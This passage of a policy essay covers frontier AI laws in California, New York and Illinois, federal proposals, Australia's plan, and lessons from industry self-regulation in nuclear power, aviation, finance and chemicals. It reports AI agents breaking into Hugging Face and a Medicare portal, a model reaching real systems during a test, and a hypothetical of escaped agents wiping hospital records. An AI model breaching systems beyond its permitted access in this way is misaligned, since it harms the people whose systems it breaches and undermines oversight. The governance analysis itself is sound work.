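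According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's governor signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed those changes into law in March 2026. The replacement text, which the New York State Assembly (2026) printed that January, is mostly taken from California's law, including the finding that major developers had already established frameworks voluntarily. It drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the new version also cut the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and replaced a test based on a company's spending on computing with California's test of $500 million in revenue.

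New York's law is stricter than California's in a few ways. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, where California asks how it "approaches" them, and it must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The most promising addition is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. The office can write rules and may add reporting and publication requirements without another legislative vote. It is unclear whether it could also tell a company where to set its thresholds.

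Illinois enacted the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. From January 2028, SB 315 requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) describes this as "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the conditions in the enacted law. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents but may restrict copying and note-taking. It must then publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

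The law firm Akerman had pointed out that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that a developer was following its own framework. The Illinois audit provides one, but it checks only compliance, so an auditor would have to sign a favourable report for a company that had followed a weak framework perfectly. Critics raised the same problem with OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law.

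Companies helped shape the Illinois law. Amendments that clarified auditors' qualifications and protected proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law. Audacy reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, although the large developers preferred a federal framework. It also reports that the industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. That objection has some merit. Only five senators voted against the bill, and the House passed it unanimously.

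### What hardened

| Text | Who sets the thresholds | Who decides whether a model has crossed one | Who decides whether safeguards are sufficient | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies, 2023 | Company | Company | Company | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Company, with government input "as appropriate" | Company | Company | None |
| EU code with the AI Act, 2025 | Company | Company, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission can run its own tests | Company, but the Commission can order more | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
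| California SB 53 | Company | Company | Company | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Company | Company | Company | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Company | Company | Company, with an auditor checking compliance | $1 million, then $3 million |

The thresholds column hardly changes over three years. Legislators required companies to have a framework, publish it and follow it, and allowed officials to punish those that do not. They let each company set the level of danger at which it must act.

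The promise to halt work on unsafe models became weaker as the texts became more binding. At Seoul, companies promised not to develop or release a model they could not make safe enough, and the EU code includes a version of this promise. The three state laws do not, although New York legislators passed such a provision before having to give it up. If a company's framework contains a condition for halting, SB 53 makes it enforceable, but only until the company publishes a new framework without it.

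*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the states' approach. It argues that compulsory transparency is the right way to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to avoid fixing a threshold in a statute, but a weaker reason for denying officials the power to question a threshold that a company has set too high, since an agency could do that case by case.

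The states did create a template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing the same core definitions, thresholds and structure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework. In New York, though, following the blueprint meant weakening a law that the legislature had already passed. Illinois went further than California, and the ratchet theory does not explain which way a state will go.

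### The route through the courts

A voluntary text can also acquire legal force without any legislature. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards already have some in American courts, through the law of negligence. A person who sues for negligence normally has to show four things:

1. The defendant owed a duty of care.
2. It did not take reasonable care.
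3. That failure caused the harm.
4. The harm is one that the law compensates.

Voluntary standards can help a court decide whether a developer took reasonable care. Suppose a developer's agents break out of an internal test and wipe a hospital's records. The hospital could show the court the Seoul commitments, the EU code and a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and argue that a careful developer monitors its agents. If the developer had promised such monitoring in a published framework, the hospital could use that as evidence that the company knew of the danger and thought the precaution practical.

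The company might answer that few developers monitored agents at the time. The standard reply is the tugboat case of 1932. Kierans and colleagues stress that the court weighed the cost of a working radio against the value of the cargo the owners lost for lack of one. A court could likewise compare the cost of monitoring with the likely harm. The extra computing power for OpenAI's newer monitoring is a real expense, but perhaps a modest one compared with the destruction of a hospital database.

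Statutes can make this route easier. Under California's rules of evidence, courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a law meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of injury they suffered. SB 53 gives no private right to sue, but its duties add to those in other laws, so a company cannot use the Act to escape a negligence claim. A plaintiff might therefore argue that a developer broke SB 53 by ignoring its own framework and should have to show that it took care. No settled case law supports this yet, and a judge might decide that the Act was meant to give the public access to information, not to protect individuals from injury.

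Duball reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, a class action in San Francisco under California's computer fraud law. They cite SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce, to argue that OpenAI cannot use the agents' autonomy as a defense.

Negligence law has serious limits as a source of safety rules. Courts act after someone has been harmed, and a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. American judges are also wary of treating a firm's own stricter policy as the legal standard, because that would punish firms for promising more than they had to. The law is less developed outside the United States. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned its proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, which leaves victims there mostly with national laws.

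### A White House accord with no penalty

The American federal government moved in the other direction. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball reports that the companies will adopt controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, and give the staff who oversee this enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems. They will undergo third-party evaluation, and an independent committee of the board will review reports on the controls.

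The accord is in some ways more demanding than SB 53. California asks a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, whereas the accord's signatories agreed to have them. The board committee is also new to this chain of texts. But the accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". When he listed the agencies that would deal with misconduct, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball notes, not the Federal Trade Commission, which normally pursues companies for breaking promises to the public. The omission weakens one way a voluntary commitment might become enforceable.

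Congress had not filled the gap. Trump still opposed federal legislation. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles that a House task force had proposed, and he called consensus "elusive". The prospects had looked better a few weeks earlier, when *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders, urging them to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition accepted that voluntary agreements had improved outsiders' view of frontier development but argued that they would still fall short without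 binding rules.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord "is a start." *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, within about two months, the White House's SI Force, a body working on advanced AI, set frontier developers a deadline of 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline carries more weight than a promise, but it is not a law. Companies that depend on the administration's goodwill will probably meet it, but a later president could quickly drop it.

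Anthropic's conduct that autumn also complicates the idea that companies will push for their own practice to become law. In June it had publicly proposed a federal law that would let the government block a model. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the leading House bill and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. This is one critic's reading of a leaked discussion draft, though Hashim notes that AI safety advocates widely shared this view.

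### The December bills and Australia's plan

By the first week of December, Congress had three substantial bills before it. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift, since federal override had been the companies' main request.

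| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
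| Republican sponsor | None on the revised bill | None | One, Maloy |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) wrote that the July version could become the first comprehensive federal framework. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, co-led that version with Trahan but has not put his name to the revised one. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues regard this as a formal version of what the administration already does.

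The SAFE draft departs furthest from company practice because it would transfer all three decisions to the government. The government would write the standards, its evaluators would test models before internal or external use, and the Commerce Secretary could refuse a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. CAISI could also require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain set levels of human oversight. In practice, it could forbid a company from fully automating its AI research, a power that no company framework gives an outsider.

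Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. One Republican sponsor is also little support in a Congress where the parties have disagreed about AI for years. All three bills could fail, but their text is good evidence that some legislators now want much more than a duty to publish a framework.

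Australia's government announced its own law on 10 November. According to *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026), an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal in June. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and promised six obligations for the most advanced developers: secure their models, identify and manage serious risks, submit models to independent evaluation, report significant incidents quickly, publish safety and security frameworks, and update their practices as standards change. A new regulator would be able to impose penalties.

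There was no bill in November, although Mills's headline calls this legislation. The government expects to introduce one in early 2027 and has not settled the penalties, the thresholds or exactly which companies the bill will cover. It has also suggested a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm. The six obligations resemble the Seoul commitments, and one is to publish a framework.

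### What caused the laws

The voluntary texts explain much of what the laws contain, less of why governments passed them, and very little of when. The timing differs sharply between the states and the federal governments in Washington and Canberra.

No dramatic incident preceded the state laws. California's governor signed in September 2025 and New York's in December. The Illinois legislature passed its bill in the spring of 2026, before the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents, and the governor signed it on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Something other than an incident must have prompted these laws, and the legislators' own findings point to existing company practice. Legislators could require what companies already did without anyone proving it was impossible.

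The Seoul commitments contributed indirectly. The findings in California and New York credit the developers and do not mention the commitments. But between the summit and Newsom's signature, the number of company frameworks grew from three to about a dozen, which made it easier for legislators to describe the practice as the industry's. The commitments were probably not essential, because Wiener had drafted a bill requiring written safety protocols before the summit, when he had very few company examples to work from.

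How far each state went depended on politics. Newsom rejected a bill that would have forbidden unreasonably risky releases and signed one without that prohibition. New York's governor negotiated the same prohibition out of that state's bill. In both states, the provisions that survived were the ones that leading companies could already meet, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported the later Illinois law. Defenders can fairly say that company practice was supposed to set a legal minimum in this way. Critics can reply that the governors also went no further than that practice. The evidence fits both views, because nobody can observe what the governors would have signed if the companies had had no safety frameworks.

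South Korea and Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, offer a rough comparison. South Korea passed an AI law in December 2024 that requires developers of the largest models to manage those models' risks, but its parliament had been discussing such laws for several years. Britain promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. If the commitments themselves drove legislation, Britain should have been among the first countries to legislate.

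Incidents were more important in Australia and in Congress. The Australian prime minister announced a law after an AI agent got into a government system, and the review of that incident supplied the recommendations. In the United States, the coalition that wrote to the Senate said it was acting because of the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. The recent election was also a factor. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, and some of the December bills may be early statements of what their sponsors will do with a majority. The voluntary texts still affected the contents of the proposals, most obviously in Australia, where the government's response to the break-in included a duty to publish frameworks.

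The legislation that followed incidents also shifts more decisions from companies to government. The three state laws leave the decisions with the company, while the December bills would let the government stop a model. Companies had not offered this power in any voluntary text, though OpenAI and Anthropic had each proposed something like it for a federal law. This evidence suggests that voluntary practice made it easier to pass laws requiring what careful companies already do, but that legislators drafted laws taking decisions away from companies only after a visible failure.

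The sponsors of the three state laws, which had turned a voluntary practice into law, seem to have drawn a similar conclusion about speed. On 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" and asked the frontier labs to negotiate a voluntary framework among themselves for slowing development, with third parties able to verify it. They asked for this because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they insisted that it would not replace government action.

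## What self-regulation achieved in nuclear power, aviation, finance and chemicals

The sponsors of the state laws asked frontier labs to agree on rules among themselves, which other dangerous industries have tried. Defenders of industry-written rules usually cite nuclear power and aviation, which became much safer. Critics cite the chemical industry, whose leading firms adopted a detailed code and then cut their pollution no faster than firms that hadn't adopted it. Both sides cite finance. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls such efforts rare and identifies only six that seem relevant to AI and have left enough information to study.

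Companies wrote at least some of the rules in all four industries. The industries differed more in what happened to a company that ignored those rules.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and confused operators cut back the cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake without serious harm. The lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. By the end of 1979, US utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to make sure that operators at every plant learned about near misses at the others.

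INPO writes standards that go beyond the legal minimum. About every two years it sends a team to each plant, including staff from other utilities, and grades the plant on what the team finds. It keeps the grades from the public but tells the heads of the member companies how their plants compare, so an executive whose plant gets a bad grade has to face colleagues who know about it.

INPO can't fine a company or close a plant, so it depends on outside pressure, some of it from insurance. In an essay on AI liability, Reddy explains how the Price-Anderson Act gave operators a reason to watch one another. Each must buy as much private cover as the market offers, and after a major accident at any American plant, every licence holder has to pay towards the damage beyond that cover. The utilities' own mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums for damage to plants.

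Insurance alone did not achieve much. The shared payments that Congress added in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, gave operators a financial interest in their neighbours' safety, but until INPO existed they had no good way to find out how safe their neighbours were. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that the private insurance pool offers only $500 million of cover, less than insurers provide for a single airliner.

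The stronger pressure comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can shut a reactor. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. After the shutdown, INPO sent the company's directors a harsh assessment, and the chairman and president soon left. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox quote Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard study of INPO and called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They also note that INPO has twice given its own findings on a member to the NRC.

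Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and every utility joined INPO at once, leaving no non-members for comparison. Both INPO's visitors and the NRC's inspectors also missed serious damage at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's steel lid.

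The international version is the closer parallel to texts like the Paris Call. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which began work in 1989. It too sends teams of peers to inspect plants and keeps their reports confidential. No world regulator backs it, so a bad report has consequences only if the operator, its fellow members or its national regulator acts on it.

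Japan had peer review, as the United States did, but it lacked a regulator that operators feared, and the Fukushima accident showed how much that matters. Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the Fukushima plant, belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) when a tsunami wrecked three of the plant's reactors in 2011. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry concluded the next year that the industry had captured its regulator, which had let the company put off protective measures that both knew were needed. After the accident, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews.

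### Aviation

A TWA airliner approaching Washington in December 1974 descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and nearly hit the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by paying for a national reporting system, which opened in 1976, and asked NASA to run it because NASA can't punish pilots. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days normally escapes a penalty. CircleID's *Safe for Whom* describes one such report. The author, a private pilot in California, clipped the corner of restricted airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction. The mistake had no consequences, so without the report the FAA might never have learned of the ambiguous wording.

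Airlines then built their own programmes to analyse flight recordings and staff reports for early signs of trouble, and they share the results with one another and the FAA. After two major crashes in 1996, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed a joint team that aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and it reported a cut of 83%. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) puts a passenger's risk of dying at under 1 in 98 million and attributes this to shared data, anonymity and an understanding that airlines do not compete on safety.

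Some of this improvement came from better equipment, such as the alarms that warn pilots of approaching ground, which the FAA made compulsory. The FAA licenses every airline, aircraft and pilot and can ground any of them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites the 2014 EU law that requires people in aviation to report safety events and authorities to exchange the reports. The voluntary programmes therefore operate within one of the strictest licensing systems in any industry.

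Collecting reports doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found more than 15,000 cases of planes and helicopters coming too close near the airport in FAA data from the preceding three years.

Frontier AI has a small equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which member companies share information about flaws in models, attempts to tamper with them and dangerous new capabilities. That November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how companies had implemented the agreement or how much they used it. *Beyond Training* draws on a proposal to borrow more from aviation by separating incident reports from liability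 and having an independent authority investigate. Both changes would be fairly inexpensive to adopt.

A harder problem is that AI companies can fail to notice their own incidents, whereas a pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it. One of Anthropic's models gained access to real systems during a test in January 2026, and the company discovered this only when it widened a search of its own records. Even a perfect reporting system couldn't have passed on a warning before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, because nobody had yet noticed the January incident. AI companies would have to search their transcripts routinely before an aviation-style scheme could help them much.

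Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, make the most developed case for learning from aviation and nuclear power. They draw four lessons from each, using regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories, and conclude that voluntary initiatives can put companies' expertise and resources to good use. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, so they don't expect industry groups to do everything. But they chose these industries because industry groups had helped to make them safer, and we can't tell which shared features made the difference without also studying an industry where self-regulation failed.

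### Finance

FINRA, the brokers' private regulator, is the precedent that AI companies now cite most. Brokers' fees fund its budget of about $1.3 billion, and its rules cover how brokers treat customers, supervise staff and keep records. Federal law requires brokerage firms to join FINRA, so they cannot choose a more lenient body. Thomas explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public regulator, keeps control by reviewing FINRA's rules. Major rules need the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. A majority of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry.

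FINRA can fine a broker, order it to repay customers, suspend it or ban it for life. The broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Finance is the only one of the four industries whose own body has the power to put a member out of business.

FINRA's record is mixed. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that Nasdaq dealers hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for most of the heavily traded stocks they studied. Prices then moved in eighths, so avoiding the odd ones kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter or more, at customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police that market and had missed the practice. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle lawsuits, and the SEC made the predecessor give more board seats to the public. FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, as did the SEC, which had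 received detailed warnings about him.

Three other economists, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, later used FINRA's public records to count misconduct among American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. That isn't very impressive for a body that can ban people, though the count depended on FINRA's records. The study can't show how much worse brokers would behave without FINRA, since there are no American brokers outside it for comparison.

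### Chemicals

Gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Polls showed that Americans made little distinction between Union Carbide and other chemical companies, and the share who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main US trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care and required its members to follow it. According to Nash, who studied such codes, trade associations impose them in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

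The programme King and Lenox describe had ten principles and more than a hundred management practices. Members had to reduce waste continually, but each company set its own targets, much as each signatory at Seoul later set its own capability thresholds. Every year a company assessed itself, its chief executive signed the result, and the association filed it, but no outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

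US law requires factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals each year, and King and Lenox used these reports to test the programme. They took 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms over the years 1987 to 1996 and made the comparison in stages:

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol.
2. For each type of factory and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that.
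3. They combined the plants' scores into one for each firm, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

Dirtier firms were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar plants. When King and Lenox tracked the same firms over time to control for fixed differences between them, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left during the period, which limited that test. Neither analysis showed any benefit from joining. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, but reductions sped up after 1990 only among non-members.

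Companies that join a code may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this problem by looking at each firm's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole. Dow is then more likely to join, for reasons unrelated to its plant in Louisiana. If the code works, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner than similar plants whose owners did not join.

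A study of 2,735 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 did not find that joining Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, reduced pollution. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants had 7 to 9% more toxic air pollution for their size than comparable plants. The average plant was cutting that figure by about 6% a year, so joining seems to have set plants back by roughly a year. The method assumes that a firm doesn't apply what it learns at one plant to its others, which is debatable, though the researchers' statistical checks supported it. They add that most self-regulatory schemes are hard to evaluate because nearly every firm joins at the same time. Of the programmes covered here, Responsible Care is the only one with a good comparison group, and it did worst.

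This result is limited to the code as it stood before 2002, when members did not need outside certification. Defenders of the code can also point out that the accident-prevention rules Congress added to the Clean Air Act have much in common with Responsible Care, as Coglianese and Nash (2006) note in *Management-Based Strategies*. Those rules require companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out what a catastrophic accident would look like and write a plan to prevent one. Congress and the trade association were working on the problem at about the same time, so the code may not have influenced the law. But legislators evidently thought the companies' approach was worth requiring, with the Environmental Protection Agency enforcing it.

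### The conditions compared with AI

King and Lenox hypothesize that an industry code needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. The other three cases fit this hypothesis, but four industries are too few to prove it. The table lists other conditions that seem to have helped.

| Condition | Nuclear power (US) | Aviation (US) | Finance (US) | Chemicals, before 2002 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
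|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a firm stay out? | Not in practice | Not without a licence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who inspects? | Peers and the NRC | The FAA, with the airlines' own programmes | FINRA and the SEC | For the code, only the firm itself | Outside evaluators, mostly by invitation |
| Heaviest penalty | The NRC closes the plant | The FAA grounds the airline | FINRA bans the broker | Expulsion, never used | The European Commission withdraws the model from the EU |
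| What another firm's failure costs | Shared payments and reputation | Reputation | Usually little | Reputation | Reputation |
| Public measure of results | Shutdowns and reported events | Accidents | Disciplinary records | Each plant's emissions | None that firms share |

Frontier AI resembles the chemical industry before 2002 more than it resembles nuclear power, aviation or finance. It has gained some of the missing parts since the Seoul summit, such as the Commission's powers and the Illinois audits, but a company can still stay out of every voluntary scheme. RAND compared seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical sites, and likewise doubted that self-regulation by AI companies would be adequate under competitive pressure. It also warned that overly strict rules could shut out small firms.

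Whether a company can avoid the rules seems to matter more than how much it competes. Regulation shielded the utilities behind INPO from most competition, which made it easier for them to cooperate, and AI companies have no such protection. But brokers compete fiercely and still operate under FINRA's rules, because a rival cannot gain an advantage by leaving.

Fear for a shared reputation isn't enough either, as King and Lenox explain in the case of chemicals. Unlike fishermen who overfish a lake and lose their own catch, a polluting company loses only if people find out and blame it, so its trade association can protect members by managing perceptions. Membership can also act as a "smoke screen" that makes careless firms look like careful ones, and can help a company argue in court that it followed common practice. AI companies are more like the chemical firms than the fishermen, except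 where the dangers would also reach their own staff and customers.

Economists could test whether Responsible Care worked only because the law made every large factory publish its emissions. Nobody could run the same study on the Seoul commitments, because AI companies do not have to report any common figure, such as how many times a model got out of a test environment. A shared count like this would let outsiders see whether members of a future scheme do better than non-members.

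### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a FINRA-like body to test the strongest AI models before release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to turn his proposal into an organisation of their own. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that most of the money would have to come from industry, to attract good engineers and pay for large-scale testing. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that within a week of the proposal, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. By 23 July, a federal body looked likely enough that the Council on Foreign Relations published advice on how to build it, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

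*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, in The Information, reports that officials circulated a draft executive order creating a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, but that the plan then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. Drawing on the same reporting for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the process halted after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it publicly, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got involved.

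They carried on without the government. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body, provisionally the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 李 lists its intended functions:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
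- specify what the laboratories must do to meet their earlier voluntary commitments
- certify the auditors who examine models and companies

The third function would be the most useful because a body of engineers could settle what a threshold for biological weapons should measure, a question the Seoul commitments left to each company. Certifying auditors would help answer TechNet's objection that auditors in Illinois have no national standards to apply.

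The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI already does some testing for the government, but some planners thought it lacked the resources to keep up. The planners were considering METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, though they had not yet contacted everyone on their lists. METR evaluates these same companies, so if Barnes took the post, SAFA would need a rule to keep her out of decisions on which evaluators to certify.

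It was also unclear which companies SAFA would cover, because the planners had not settled on a definition of a frontier model. They expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round, and to bring them in if their models reached a threshold that SAFA would set. Developers left out would avoid the costs but have no say in the rules, like the open-source developers exempt from the White House's testing plan. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel". The safety concern is that a member that delays a model for testing could lose customers to a company outside SAFA.

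SAFA's largest gap is its powers over its own members, which Stan notes nobody has set out. This may be hard to fix, because three companies that agreed to suspend a competitor's model would probably face an antitrust suit, which the chemical firms also feared. FINRA can ban a broker because Congress gave it that role and the SEC reviews its decisions. The three companies modeled SAFA on FINRA, but they lost the executive order, so SAFA lacks the government backing that gives FINRA its force.

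Defenders of SAFA have a better precedent in INPO, which no law created and which cannot punish anyone. SAFA could work the same way if a regulator were ready to act on its findings. The European Commission and the American states with frontier AI laws are the obvious candidates. Pressure from Congress is also likely to grow. After the November elections, the law firm WilmerHale warned AI companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to expect more investigations and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Companies that fear investigations may respond by seeking the protection of a respected standard or by promising less.

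By early December the companies had not announced SAFA's launch. The White House has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so they will probably have to choose auditors before any body exists to certify them.

### A compulsory body under a public supervisor

Writing in Lawfare in April 2026, before the summer's incidents, Thomas, a Harvard law student, proposed something much closer to the real FINRA. Congress would create a new agency and require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join a single self-regulatory organisation, which he suggests building from the Frontier Model Forum. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors whom the agency approves. Member fees would fund the organisation, so it could offer engineers market salaries, which a government department cannot.

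In his example, a developer's new model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. The rules then require a fixed set of further tests before release, and if the results are poor, the developer must improve its safeguards or withhold the model. A developer that released it anyway would face a fine, and the organisation could suspend the model. If the organisation failed to act, the agency could go to court itself. Minor rule changes, such as replacing a test that models have outgrown, could take effect immediately, and the agency could reverse them later.

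Thomas thinks this would end the race to cut corners, and that a statute would protect the companies' cooperation from antitrust law. He cites Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as the kind of retreat a shared rule would prevent. Compared with the cases in the table above, his plan would provide compulsory membership, inspection and penalties together.

The weak point of a FINRA-style body for AI is its small membership. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, and none of them can dominate it. An AI version might have a dozen, each with a board seat and a good deal of political influence. Thomas acknowledges this and relies on independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. He adds that a dozen companies are easier to watch than thousands. That is true, but Madoff's case suggests that a supervisor with good information and the power to act can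 still do nothing.

The other difficulty is that only Congress can make membership compulsory. The Commerce Department regulator in the three December bills could serve as the supervisor Thomas wants. If SAFA opens first, three of its largest members would already have written its rules and its definition of "frontier" by the time the regulator had to decide whether to recognise it.

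## What would have existed without these texts

Defenders also argue that, however good or bad the companies' practice was, governments in 2023 and 2024 had to choose between a text based on it and no text on frontier models at all. If so, many objections to codification lose their force, because a minimum with gaps is better than none. Nobody can test this claim directly, but governments have written texts on AI without starting from a company's draft, and researchers proposed others, so there is some evidence of what the alternatives looked like.

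### A binding treaty without frontier models

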